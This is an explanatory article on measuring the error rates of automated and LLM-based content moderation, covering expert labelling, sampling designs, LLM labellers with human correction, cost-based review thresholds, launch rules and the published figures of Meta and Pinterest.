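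The kind of error matters more than the number. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested a general-purpose classifier with deliberately corrupted training labels. Accuracy fell by an estimated 0.1 percentage points when 3.5% of labels were wrong at random, and by 1.3 points when the same share of errors consistently confused similar categories. Tired reviewers who press the wrong button make roughly random errors, while reviewers who have all learned to treat reclaimed slurs as attacks make consistent ones.

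A test may not reveal reviewers' mistakes if the same reviewers labeled both the training data and the test data. The model would repeat a mistake, the test labels would contain it too, and the team would record the decision as correct. Separate expert labels are the main protection against this. TSPA warns of a similar problem when a company reuses a model's outputs as labels, because the model can become more confident in its own bias.

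### Languages with few expert labels

Setting this standard is harder in languages other than English. TSPA notes that English has more data and more people who can evaluate a model's results, and that companies often base reviewers in a few large hubs, where local cultural perspectives can influence the labels. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested their model only in US English, although its base model supports other languages.

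Hiring native speakers is necessary but doesn't remove disagreement. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arab annotators judged 448 Arabic Facebook posts. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their own opinions, so the written rules helped only partly.

Labelling need not take long. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) assumes that a moderator can review 100 tweets an hour and that each tweet needs three reviewers. At that rate, 1,000 tweets would take 30 hours. Experts who write down their reasons might take four times as long, or 120 hours, which is three weeks' work for one person.

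It is probably harder to find people who know both the language and the policy, and to check that they apply it consistently. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which labelled the sentiment of Bangla comments, required its 14 annotators to reach a kappa of 0.65 in a trial round before starting, and all of them did. During the main work, 2% of the comments were hidden tests with known answers, and anyone whose agreement fell too low had to retrain and qualify again.

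A company that lays off a language team, as TikTok may be doing in Dublin, loses some of the people best able to do this work. It may still have a model that moderates in that language, but it will be much harder to tell how often the model is wrong.

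## Sampling decisions and estimating error rates

Even a team with experts in every language can review only a tiny share of its systems' decisions. At 100 posts an hour, one person would need 250 working weeks to review the million posts in the running example. Teams therefore label a random sample and estimate the error rates from it. Measuring wrongful removals takes fairly few labels, because they make up 10% of the 9,000 removals. Measuring missed violations takes many more, because they make up only 0.19% of the 991,000 posts left up.

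### Estimating precision from a sample of removals

The team draws posts at random from its log of removals, and experts decide whether each one broke the rule. The log has to include every removal in the period, whether software or a person made it. Appealed removals are a poor substitute for a random sample, because users choose which removals to appeal. The team also needs a copy of each post as it was when it was removed, because users edit and delete posts.

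Suppose the experts check 400 of the 9,000 removals and find 40 wrong. The estimated precision is 90%, but another 400 posts would have given a slightly different answer. The usual formula for the margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the estimated precision and n is the number of posts checked. With p = 0.9 and n = 400, the margin is about 3 percentage points, giving an interval of 87% to 93%. The factor of 1.96 makes this a 95% confidence interval, meaning that if the team repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true precision. That range corresponds to between about 640 and 1,160 wrongful removals.

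The same 400 labels would give almost the same margin for nine million removals. But halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so detecting small changes requires large samples. If the team checks 400 removals in each of two quarters, the margin on the difference is about 4 points, so a rise from 90% to 91% could easily be due to chance. Measuring the difference to within one point would take about 7,000 labels in each quarter.

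Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes labelling samples of the content the company has acted against and calculating a 95% range. Because labellers make mistakes, two people may review the same item, with a third to break ties.

The confidence interval doesn't allow for labelling mistakes. If the labellers misjudged 5% of the rightful removals and 5% of the wrongful ones, a true precision of 90% would come out as 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). Labelling more posts would narrow the interval around 86% without correcting the error.

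### The denominator problem

For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, but also that it had removed less than 0.1% of content in error. The second figure is so small because Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). A simple formula connects the figures:

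wrongful removals as a share of all content = share of content removed × (1 − precision)

In the running example, that is 0.9% × 10%, or 0.09%. Someone about to post something harmless faces a risk of roughly 0.09% that the system will remove it. If the system has already removed a post, the chance that the removal was wrong is 10%.

A service can improve the smaller figure by removing less content, which limits its usefulness as a measure of progress. The second and third rows of the table below show what might happen if the system in the running example made half as many removals.

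| | Removals | Wrongful removals | Precision | Wrongful removals as a share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 9,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.09% |
| Half the removals, same precision | 4,500 | 450 | 90% | 0.045% |
| Half the removals, lower precision | 4,500 | 675 | 85% | 0.068% |

In the last row, the system has become less accurate when it acts, but both the number of mistakes and their share of all posts have fallen by a quarter.

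Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began reducing over-enforcement. But it was also removing much less content. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals on Facebook fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025, and that action against hateful content was at its lowest since 2018. Some of the fall in mistakes probably came from the fall in removals. The precision figures that Meta first published in its next quarterly report are more informative.

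Even a tiny error rate can affect many posts. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, Nightingale puts Meta's totals at more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. If those totals cover the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed more than half a million items a day on average.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. On Instagram, the share of removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to about 8%. Facebook's precision may not have changed, since the earlier figure was "more than 90%". Both new figures are close to the top of the 80 to 90% range that Meta estimated for December 2024, though that estimate left out large-scale spam.

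Meta presents these headline figures without sample sizes or ranges, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is real. The mix of removals may also have changed. If a service removes more obvious spam and less borderline speech, its precision will rise even if it treats each kind of content the same way as before. Meta also says it is still expanding what the metric covers.

A quarterly average can also hide a brief spike in errors. Meta reported that its rate of mistakes was steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for "a very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. If false positives had doubled for three days, their total for the quarter would have risen by only about 3%.

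### Breaking precision down by language, rule and severity

An average can hide a high error rate for one group of users. Suppose that 450 of the 9,000 removals in the running example are in a less common language, and that only 52% of those are correct. If precision in the other languages is 92%, overall precision is still 90%.

A sample of 400 removals would contain about 20 in the less common language, and the margin of error for those 20 would be about 22 points. The team might notice a problem but couldn't measure its size accurately. Sampling that language separately and labeling 200 of its removals would reduce the margin to 7 points or less. To calculate overall precision, the team would weight each language by its share of removals, because otherwise the extra labels would lower the average.

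Meta's precision figures are global averages for each app. The company says that it labels content in multiple languages and is confident that the result is representative. That may well be true of the average, but an average can hide poor performance in some languages. Meta employees have said that its automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Meta replied that "on average" its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people and catch 10% more violations, so both could be right. Precision figures for each language would help show whether the tools do worse outside English.

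The same approach works for individual rules and for different kinds of action. A system might be excellent on nudity and poor on harassment. Wrongly disabled accounts are also worth reporting separately from wrongly removed comments, because a user who loses an account loses far more. A team can also compare removals by a classifier, an LLM moderator and human reviewers, although the comparison is uneven because human reviewers usually get the harder cases.

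A team that divides its results too finely can mistake chance variation for real changes. Twenty languages and ten rules make 200 combinations, and at the usual 5% level, about ten would show a statistically significant change even if nothing had changed. Investigating them all would waste a lot of time, so it helps to draw a fresh sample for any surprising result before looking for a cause.

### Finding the missed violations

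To calculate recall, the team needs the number of correct removals, which it can estimate from the precision sample, and the number of missed violations.

If the team labeled a random 1,000 of the 991,000 posts left up, it would find only about two missed violations on average, and each would represent 991 posts. The true recall is 81%, but the team would estimate it at 100% if the sample contained no violations (a 15% chance) and at 67% or lower if it contained four or more (a 13% chance).

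With 5,000 labels, the team would find nine or ten violations and could estimate that the system missed between about 700 and 3,100 in total, which would put recall between 72% and 92%. That range is still very wide, and the labeling could easily take several weeks.

The classifier's scores can help, because many missed violations have scores just below the threshold. Suppose that the 20,000 highest-scoring posts still up hold 1,500 of the missed violations, and that the other 971,000 posts hold 400. The team can divide its 5,000 labels between the two groups, which is called stratified sampling:

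| | Posts | Missed violations | Posts labelled | Expected violations in sample | Posts each labelled post represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 75 | 20 |
| All other posts left up | 971,000 | 400 | 4,000 | 1.6 | about 243 |

Suppose the sample turns up 75 violations in the first group and two in the second. The team multiplies each count by the number of posts that each labelled post represents:

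estimated total = 75 × 20 + 2 × 243 ≈ 1,990

Without this reweighting, the team would see 77 violations in 5,000 posts and conclude that the system had missed about 15,000, roughly eight times the true number.

If N is the number of posts in a group, n the number labelled and p the share that break the rule, the margin on the total is:

margin = 1.96 × √(N₁² × p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + N₂² × p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

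This comes to about 700, compared with 1,200 for the simple random sample. The range for recall narrows to 76–87%. A simple random sample would need about 15,000 labels to do as well.

The team assigns 4,000 of the labels to the second group, where it expects to find only one or two violations, because most of the uncertainty comes from that group. The first group is small, and the team soon has a good estimate for it. Splitting the labels equally would increase the margin to about 800. The standard rule is to allocate labels in proportion to N × √(p(1 − p)), which gives almost exactly the 1,000 and 4,000 in the table. In practice, the team has to guess p from earlier samples.

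These margins are less reliable when a sample contains so few violations. The 4,000 posts sampled from the second group would contain none nearly one time in five. The formula would then give that group a margin of zero, as if the team had proved there were no violations in it. In that case, a common rule of thumb sets the upper limit on the violation rate at 3/n, where n is the sample size. That would allow for up to about 730 missed violations in the group.

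Still, skipping the second group and labeling only posts near the threshold would be a bad idea. The team would count 1,500 missed violations and estimate recall at 84%. More seriously, it would never see violations that the classifier scores very low, such as posts using a slur too new to appear in the training data.

Severe violations may be too rare to measure even with a well-designed sample. If 20 of the 1,900 missed violations were credible threats of violence, a simple random sample of 5,000 posts would have about a one in ten chance of containing any of them. For harms like these, a team will learn more from user reports and targeted searches, although it can't use either to estimate what share of the threats it has missed.

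### Sampling by risk and by views at Pinterest

Pinterest has published the most detailed account of how a platform samples decisions and estimates error rates. Such accounts are rare. Gabani (2026) surveyed 49 sources for *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* and concluded that public evidence about real deployments is limited because it is hard to publish without exposing details that an adversary could use.

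Instead of dividing posts into two groups, Pinterest gives each one its own chance of selection. As Dobi and colleagues explain, this chance is roughly proportional to the post's views multiplied by a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score ensures that no post with any views has a zero chance. The estimate then divides each sampled post's contribution by its probability of selection:

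estimated prevalence = sum of (views × label / probability) ÷ sum of (views / probability)

The label is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If two posts have the same number of views but one was ten times as likely to be sampled, that post counts a tenth as much as the other.

The result is prevalence by views rather than by posts. Suppose that 1,899 of the missed violations in the running example had ten views each and the last one had a million. That post would account for 98% of the views of missed violations. A random sample of 5,000 posts would have only a 0.5% chance of including it, while a sample weighted towards widely viewed posts would be far more likely to include it. Weighting by views works less well for wrongful removals, because a post that the system removes at upload has no views, however many people would have seen it.

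In three policy areas, selecting by both risk score and views made violations 6 to 11 times as common in Pinterest's samples as selecting by views alone. In a simulation with invented data, Dobi and colleagues found that using the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. But giving the score too much influence can widen it. When they raised the score to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score because a few posts with very large weights dominated every estimate.

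When the simulation badly degraded the risk model's scores, the intervals were 63% wider, but the estimates remained correct on average. A team can therefore use an imperfect classifier to choose the sample without biasing the estimates.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day in the policy areas it describes. It reports that it can typically detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. This range assumes that errors on different days are independent, which Dobi and colleagues call a best case. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders must rely on the simulations and on ratios like those above.

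Pinterest can also use the same daily sample to estimate prevalence by country, part of the service and other categories, because it records how many of each sampled item's views came from each one. Estimates for small countries still have wide confidence intervals.

### LLMs as labellers

Pinterest uses an LLM to label content because human specialists can't produce 100,000 labels a day. It previously used the majority vote of three human reviewers. According to Tian and colleagues, the change cut costs by a factor of more than 30 and made labelling ten times faster. Pinterest uses the LLM to measure a policy area only after checking that its results are close enough to those of a three-person majority, and people still check a random part of the daily sample.

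For rare violations, the main danger is the LLM's false positives. Suppose an LLM catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts. If the team ran it on the 991,000 posts left up, it would flag 1,710 of the 1,900 missed violations, along with about 4,950 harmless posts. If the team accepted those labels, it would estimate recall at 55% instead of the true 81%.

There is a standard correction, called the Rogan–Gladen formula, which rearranges the earlier equation for measured prevalence (r is the share of violations caught, and f the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged):

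true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

However, the team has to know f very precisely. If it believed that f was 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the formula would give about 3,000 missed violations instead of 1,900. To estimate f to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 19,000 harmless posts, nearly four times the number of labels in the stratified sample. Pinterest monitors f and applies the correction only when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

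Pinterest also writes its measurement prompts to keep false positives low, which can mean choosing a prompt that scores worse on a golden set. Tian and colleagues tested two prompts with GPT-5 on a golden set of adult content with similar numbers of violations and harmless items. With a balanced prompt, the model was 0.9 points more accurate than a single human reviewer, but its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher. With a prompt designed to avoid false positives, it was 5.8 points less accurate than the reviewer, but its false positive rate was 0.5 points lower. The balanced prompt's high false positive rate would make it a poor choice for measuring content that makes up 0.1% of views.

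Even LLM labels can be too slow and expensive for A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a feature to different users. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu, Paek and colleagues, 2026) proposes using calibrated risk scores instead. The team uses one labelled sample to learn how often posts with a given score break the rule, then applies those rates to everything users saw in each version. This should work as long as the new feature doesn't change those rates, for instance by promoting a kind of video that the risk model has rarely seen.

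### When the labeller shares the system's mistakes

If the LLM labeller makes the same mistakes as the system it is checking, the system will look better than it is. Suppose the labeller agrees with 600 of the 900 wrongful removals and fails to recognise 1,000 of the 1,900 missed violations, but gets everything else right. The team would measure precision at 97% and recall at 91%, when the true figures are 90% and 81%.

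This is most likely when the moderator and the labeller are the same model with the same policy prompt. Pinterest keeps its labeller separate from the models that enforce its rules. That should help, but different LLMs learn from similar text and may misunderstand the same joke.

The problem could affect Meta's latest figures, the first since the company announced that it would use AI to measure prevalence. In its report for the first half of 2026, Meta said that adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. It attributed the decline to LLMs closing gaps in enforcement.

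This may be correct, but if similar LLMs also labelled the samples, violations that both sets of models missed would be absent from the figure even though users could still see them. The report's summary does not state how much of the labelling was done by AI. The new method evidently didn't lower every figure, since the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose over the same period. Meta attributes that rise to real-world events. Human labels for a random part of both samples would show how much of the fall in nudity was real.

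### Correcting an LLM with a small human sample

A team can use LLM labels without trusting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a method that combines many machine predictions with a few human labels and gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about the model. *PERRY* (2025) sets out its simplest form, which in this case would be:

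estimate = average LLM label on the posts without human labels + average of (human label − LLM label) on the posts with both

For example, suppose that people label 400 of the 9,000 removals and an LLM labels all 9,000. Among the 8,600 that people didn't label, the LLM labels 93% as correct removals. Among the other 400, the LLM labels 370 as correct and people label 358 as correct, so the LLM overcounts by 12 posts in 400, or 3 percentage points. The corrected estimate of precision is 93% − 3% = 90%.

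The correction also covers mistakes that the LLM shares with the moderation system, provided that people don't make them too. It only works if the 400 posts are a random sample of the same removals. The people labelling the posts should also not see the LLM's answers, because they might just agree with them.

The benefit depends on how often the LLM and the people disagree. If they disagree on 20 of the 400 posts, the margin falls from 3 points to about 2.2, which is roughly what the team would get from 700 human labels alone. If they disagree on 60, the margin grows to nearly 4 points, and the team would do better to ignore the LLM. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by automatically adjusting how much the LLM's labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version in which the team multiplies every LLM label in the formula by a number, λ. Setting λ to 1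 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. Any fixed value gives an estimate that is correct on average, even when the LLM is biased.

Prediction-powered inference is less helpful for estimating missed violations. If people label 5,000 random posts from the 991,000 left up, the margin of error on the number of missed violations is 1,200 without an LLM. With the LLM that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts, the simple correction would increase the margin to almost 2,000, because the LLM's false positives outnumber the violations. The best value of λ would give a margin of about 1,050, only a small improvement on using no LLM.

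The LLM is much more useful for choosing which posts people should read. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) takes this approach and reports that it can use over 80% fewer labels than conventional methods. In the running example, the LLM flags about 6,660 of the posts left up. If people label 1,000 of those and 4,000 of the rest, then reweight the results as before, the margin falls to about 460. A simple random sample would need about 34,000 human labels to match that.

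That margin again depends on a group in which violations are extremely rare. The 984,000 or so posts that the LLM doesn't flag contain 190 violations, which both the moderation system and the LLM missed. A sample of 4,000 of these posts would contain none of these violations nearly half the time.

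## Deciding what a system may decide without a person

Once a team can estimate a system's error rates, it has to decide whether they are low enough for the system to act without a person. It can decide this separately for each type of violation and language, for example by letting software remove English spam while people still decide on harassment in Tamil.

### From the reference set to full release

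A cautious launch starts with an offline test, in which the team runs the new system on the reference set. The test quickly rules out a bad system, but a reference set isn't representative enough to show how often a good one will be wrong in normal use.

The next stage is silent running, which engineers also call shadow mode. The new system receives live posts and records what it would do, but the existing process still makes every decision. Suppose a team runs an LLM moderator silently beside the system in the running example, which removes 9,000 of 1,000,000 posts. To compare the two, the team only has to label the posts on which they differ:

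| | Posts | Violations | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old system would remove | 700 | 400 | 300 |
| Only the new system would remove | 1,200 | 900 | 300 |

The team has learned from 1,900 labels that the new system would catch 500 more violations with no increase in wrongful removals. It still doesn't know how good either system is, because the comparison leaves out the mistakes both systems make. The labels also have to come from experts who don't know which system flagged the post. If the team treated the existing reviewers' decisions as correct, the new system could never beat them, since every disagreement would count as its mistake.

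In a limited release, the system acts on a small share of posts, or on one rule in one country. The team can then learn things it couldn't learn from silent running, such as how many users appeal and whether spammers change their wording. It makes sense to begin with actions that are easy to reverse, such as demoting a post.

Before full release, the team should write down which results would make it withdraw the system, such as precision below 85% in any language, because after launch, people who have worked on the system for months will be tempted to explain away a bad figure. The company also needs enough human reviewers to take the work back. If LLMs have replaced half of Meta's human review requests, as the Financial Times reported, returning those requests to people would double the number they handle. A company that has already let those reviewers go can't do this quickly.

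### Setting thresholds from costs

To set the thresholds, a team first has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that a wrongful removal costs 4, a missed violation costs 1 and a human review costs 0.3, and that reviewers are always right. If a post has a probability p of breaking the rule, the expected costs are:

leave up = 1 × p

remove = 4 × (1 − p)

review = 0.3

Leaving the post up has a lower expected loss than a review if p is below 0.3. Removing it has a lower expected loss than a review if 4 × (1 − p) is below 0.3, which means that p is above 0.925. A person should decide when p is between those two values. Without reviewers, the system should remove every post with p above 0.8, where the two automatic actions have the same expected loss.

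The post with the slur scored 0.93, so this system would remove it without review. A team that used TSPA's example threshold of 0.99 with the same review cost would in effect be assigning a cost of 30 to a wrongful removal.

How heavily to weight each mistake and each review is a value judgement, and researchers choose very different weights. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) mainly uses 5 for a missed violation, 1 for a wrongful removal and 0.5 for a review. With those weights, a system should leave a post up if its probability of being a violation is below 0.1 and remove it if the probability is above 0.5. It would remove a post at 0.6, which the first system would send to a person.

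Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, base the cost of a review on reviewers' hourly pay and the cost of a mistake on the revenue a business would lose when customers leave. By this measure, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as a mistake. A finance department could check these figures, but they leave out harm to people who stay, such as someone who puts up with harassment because all their friends use the service.

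### When the scores or the reviewers are wrong

The thresholds work only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 93% of posts that score 0.93 break the rule. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments, each labeled with the share of human raters who called it toxic. On ordinary traffic, when the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic.

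With the first set of costs, removing a post scored at 0.97 appears to have an expected cost of 0.12. If the true probability is 0.49, the expected cost is 2.04, nearly seven times that of a review. This may overstate the problem, because a comment that half the raters call toxic doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of breaking a written rule. But a gap that large between the score and the true probability would make the thresholds meaningless.

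A team can recalibrate the scores by labelling a sample of posts and measuring how often posts with each score break the rule. In Yadav's test, this reduced the average gap between the model's scores and the raters' judgements from 0.33 to 0.13 on ordinary traffic. A gap of 0.13 is still large when automatic removal starts at 0.925.

Yadav also tested 14 recent large models, whose average calibration error ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used only 56 comments, so their ranking is unreliable.

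Asking an LLM to reason before it answers can make its calibration worse. Bachar and colleagues found that it raised the models' confidence without making that confidence more accurate. This fits what Liu and colleagues saw at Meta, where the probabilities bunched near 0 and 1.

 Reviewers make mistakes too. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that share decisions with people, gives a formula that counts both the machine's mistakes on the cases it keeps and the person's mistakes on the cases it hands over. Suppose that reviewers get 10% of violations and 10% of harmless posts wrong. The expected cost of a review becomes:

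review = 0.3 + 0.1 × p × 1 + 0.1 × (1 − p) × 4 = 0.7 − 0.3p

Comparing this with the two automatic actions gives new thresholds:

| Reviewers' error rate | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.925 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.85 |

If reviewers get more than about 31% of cases wrong, a review is never worth its cost. Under the formula, worse reviewers therefore justify more automation, even if training them better would cost less.

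### Choosing which posts people see

With perfect reviewers and the first set of costs, a review saves the most at a probability of 0.8, where either automatic action would cost 0.8 and a review saves 0.5. At 0.5, leaving the post up costs 0.5, so a review saves only 0.2. Reviews therefore don't save the most on the posts that divide opinion most evenly.

Yadav found a similar conflict in real data. The cheap model's confidence did not predict which comments divided the raters, and the model was often very confident about sarcasm and coded language. Yadav also asked the model narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, and looked for comments with several borderline answers. This found disputed comments much better, but sending them to reviewers reduced costs no more than sending random comments. The method also failed to find disputed comments in a second dataset,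 about hate speech. A team that wants people to judge satire and reclaimed slurs may have to set aside review time for them.

Bachar and colleagues trained a small second model to predict when an LLM moderator would be wrong. Its inputs were the LLM's probabilities, the LLM's stated confidence and two special answers that marked missing evidence or an unclear rule. A team could send cases with missing evidence to a senior reviewer and cases with an unclear rule to the people who write the policy.

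On English text, this method cut the cost of using GPT-4o mini to $38, from $132 with the best standard confidence measure. Trusting the LLM on every post would have cost $127, so the standard measure was worse than having no reviewers. The gains were smaller on videos in 12 languages, where the cost for GPT-4o mini fell from $37 to $22 and some other models showed no improvement. The video tests included only 45 LLM mistakes per model, the models are now old, and most of the researchers work at Zefr, a moderation vendor. The researchers also assume that a reviewer catches every mistake.

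The right thresholds also depend on how busy the reviewers are. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, argue that the usual pair of fixed thresholds works badly because the numbers of posts and available reviewers keep changing. They would send a post for review only if the expected benefit exceeded the harm from delaying other posts. In the example, if a long queue raised the expected benefit required for a review from 0.3 to 0.5, the system would send people only posts scored between 0.5 and 0.875.

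Lykouris and Weng point out that if people label only the posts the system sends them, the system gets no new information about the posts it handles alone. Their method therefore sends some posts to people mainly to get labels.

### Approval by rule, language and action

A system approved for one rule may be poor at enforcing another. The Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), which summarises a discussion among the organisation's members, reports that AI tools do fairly well on nudity, which is visible in the image. They do much worse on misinformation, which depends on facts outside the post. The same summary mentions translation errors that turned harmless Arabic phrases into violent commands.

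Many people mix languages in a single sentence, so testing each language separately leaves gaps. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares the action a system takes on a post in plain English with its action on a mixed-language version of the same content. If the actions differ, the post goes to a person. The check is simple but requires two versions of each post, so it is probably more useful before launch than on live traffic.

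The type of action matters because it changes how much harm a mistake does. If the harm from wrongly disabling an account is rated 40 instead of 4, the threshold for acting without review rises from 0.925 to 0.9925.

Approving each combination of twenty languages, ten rules and three types of action separately would take 600 approvals, which is too many for most teams. Teams can start with the largest groups and keep the existing process for everything they haven't tested. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, and that its earlier ones covered about 80 languages. It has published no test results for individual languages, and building a reference set for each one would take a huge amount of work.

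Approval should also lapse when the underlying model changes, because the same policy prompt can produce different mistakes in a different model. Kath and colleagues cite research in which some model families consistently flagged too little abuse and others too much, across several datasets and prompts. Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, for moderation, according to heise online's summary of the Financial Times report. The models in the research were much older, so the finding doesn't show whether Gemini or Muse Spark flags too little or too much. After a switch like Meta's, a team should repeat the offline test and silent running, and recalibrate the scores before it reuses any threshold.

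### Meta's launch rule and test results

Meta published its launch rule in March 2026. The company compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and makes AI the main method of enforcement only when the AI has consistently beaten the existing systems "in all of our tests". Taken literally, this rule would block a system that did better overall but worse in one language, if Meta tested that language separately.

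Meta hasn't published the tests or the accuracy benchmarks that a model must meet. It says it can quickly adjust a model if problems arise, but it hasn't said what result would make it withdraw one. If The Decoder has the dates right, LLMs had replaced about half of human review requests in 2025, before Meta published the rule, though Meta may have applied a similar rule privately.

Its claims about performance have become broader. In May 2025, Meta said that LLMs were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. By June 2026, it was claiming 13% fewer mistakes than people and 10% more violations caught. It hasn't defined a mistake, and the definition makes a big difference. In the running example, the system catches 8,100 violations, misses 1,900 and wrongly removes 900 posts. If a new system caught 10% more violations,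 "13% fewer mistakes" could mean any of the following:

| Meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" | Wrongful removals (previously 900) |
|---|---|
| 13% fewer wrongful removals | 783 |
| The share of removals that are wrong falls by 13% | 849 |
| 13% fewer mistakes of both kinds combined | 1,346 |

In the last case, wrongful removals rise by half, but the drop in missed violations more than offsets the increase. Meta's statement, quoted by Harrison Dupré, refers to mistakes "when enforcing against violating content", which suggests one of the first two meanings.

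The human baseline is also unclear. If the most experienced reviewers supplied the correct answers, the AI couldn't have beaten them, so the people it was compared with were presumably ordinary reviewers. Meta doesn't say whether they were employees or contractors, which languages they worked in, or whether they and the AI judged the same posts.

Even on the most favourable reading of Meta's claim, some users could be worse off. In the running example, 216 of the 900 wrongful removals were in a less common language. Suppose that number rose by half to 324, while wrongful removals in all other languages fell from 684 to 459. The total would fall 13% to 783, and Meta's claim would be true.

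Meta's most impressive figures are for adult sexual solicitation, where it says AI caught over two times more violating content than its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. If that rate is the share of removals that were wrong, twice as many removals at a 60% lower rate would mean only 20% fewer wrongful removals. The AI may also have scanned posts that never reached the review teams, in which case some of the gain came from looking at more content rather than from better judgement.

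In November 2026, Meta attributed the 13% and 10% figures to its "latest tests", although they were the same as in June. Meta didn't say whether the figures came from Gemini, Muse Spark or both. If they came from Gemini, they provide little evidence about the model that replaced it.

### Decisions kept for people

Meta reserves reports to law enforcement and appeals against disabled accounts for people. It doesn't reserve the original decisions to disable accounts, so if a user doesn't appeal, a person may never review their case. Meta doesn't mention appeals against removed posts either, although EU law limits how far platforms can automate those. It also promises that people will make the "most complex, high-impact decisions" but doesn't define them.

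TikTok has been less specific. Its promise of more "judgement-based" jobs describes the staff it wants rather than the decisions they will make.

The cost formula helps explain Meta's choices. If wrongly disabling an account has a weight of 40, the system needs to be right more than 99.25% of the time to act alone. To confirm that, a team would have to check about 400 of its decisions and find no mistakes. A false report to the police could easily deserve ten times that weight, and the team would then need about 4,000 decisions without a mistake. Few teams could find that many cases for one rule in one language.

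The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, also singled out reports to the police in its 2025 proposals for automated detection. SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), by the lawyer Graham Smith, quotes the draft criteria, which tell services to minimise false reports of child abuse material and grooming, keep the effort spent on human review proportionate to the technology's accuracy, and review likely false positives first. The draft set no numerical limits, and Smith objects that two similar services could reach completely different conclusions about how many mistakes are acceptable.

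Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published in November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unknown child abuse images. Such technology predicts whether an image shows abuse instead of matching it to a known image, so it matters more that a person checks each detection before anyone reports it to the police. Ofcom will consult in spring 2027 on extending this kind of technology to other harms.

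## Monitoring a live system and learning from appeals

A moderation system that did well in tests before launch can start making different mistakes when users invent a new slur, a country holds an election, or the supplier of its language model updates the model. Engineers call this drift, a change in content, users or the system itself that makes earlier test results unreliable. The team therefore has to keep measuring the system's performance after release, quickly enough to catch a fault before it affects many people.

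### What to watch

Suppose that the million posts in the running example are one day's uploads. Without labelling anything, the team can track the number of removals under each rule and in each language, and the distribution of the classifier's scores. If 2% of posts usually score between 0.8 and 0.99, and one day 3% do, the review queue will grow by half. The team can't tell why from the scores alone. Users may be posting more abuse, or a harmless joke that resembles it, or an engineer may have changed the model. The team can detect a change in the live system by running the same few thousand old posts through it every day and checking whether their scores change.

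Score charts are less useful for LLM moderators because LLM probabilities bunch near 0 and 1. The team would mainly watch the share of posts that the LLM labels as violations.

Time to action is the delay between an upload or a user's report and the decision. In Saudi Arabia, the social network Jodel (2026) took an average of 31 minutes to resolve reports of discrimination and violence in the second half of 2025, excluding actions by automated models. An average can hide a few threats that wait for days, so it helps to also track the slowest 1% of cases.

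User reports are one of the few easy ways to find missed violations, but only if somebody reads them. Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026) describes a test by the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism. Its researchers used Instagram's ordinary reporting system to flag 253 accounts and posts they considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19. The League may read the rules more strictly than Meta does, so leaving up the other 234 was not necessarily a mistake. But in 20 cases, Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report. A team should count those separately from reports it reviewed and rejected.

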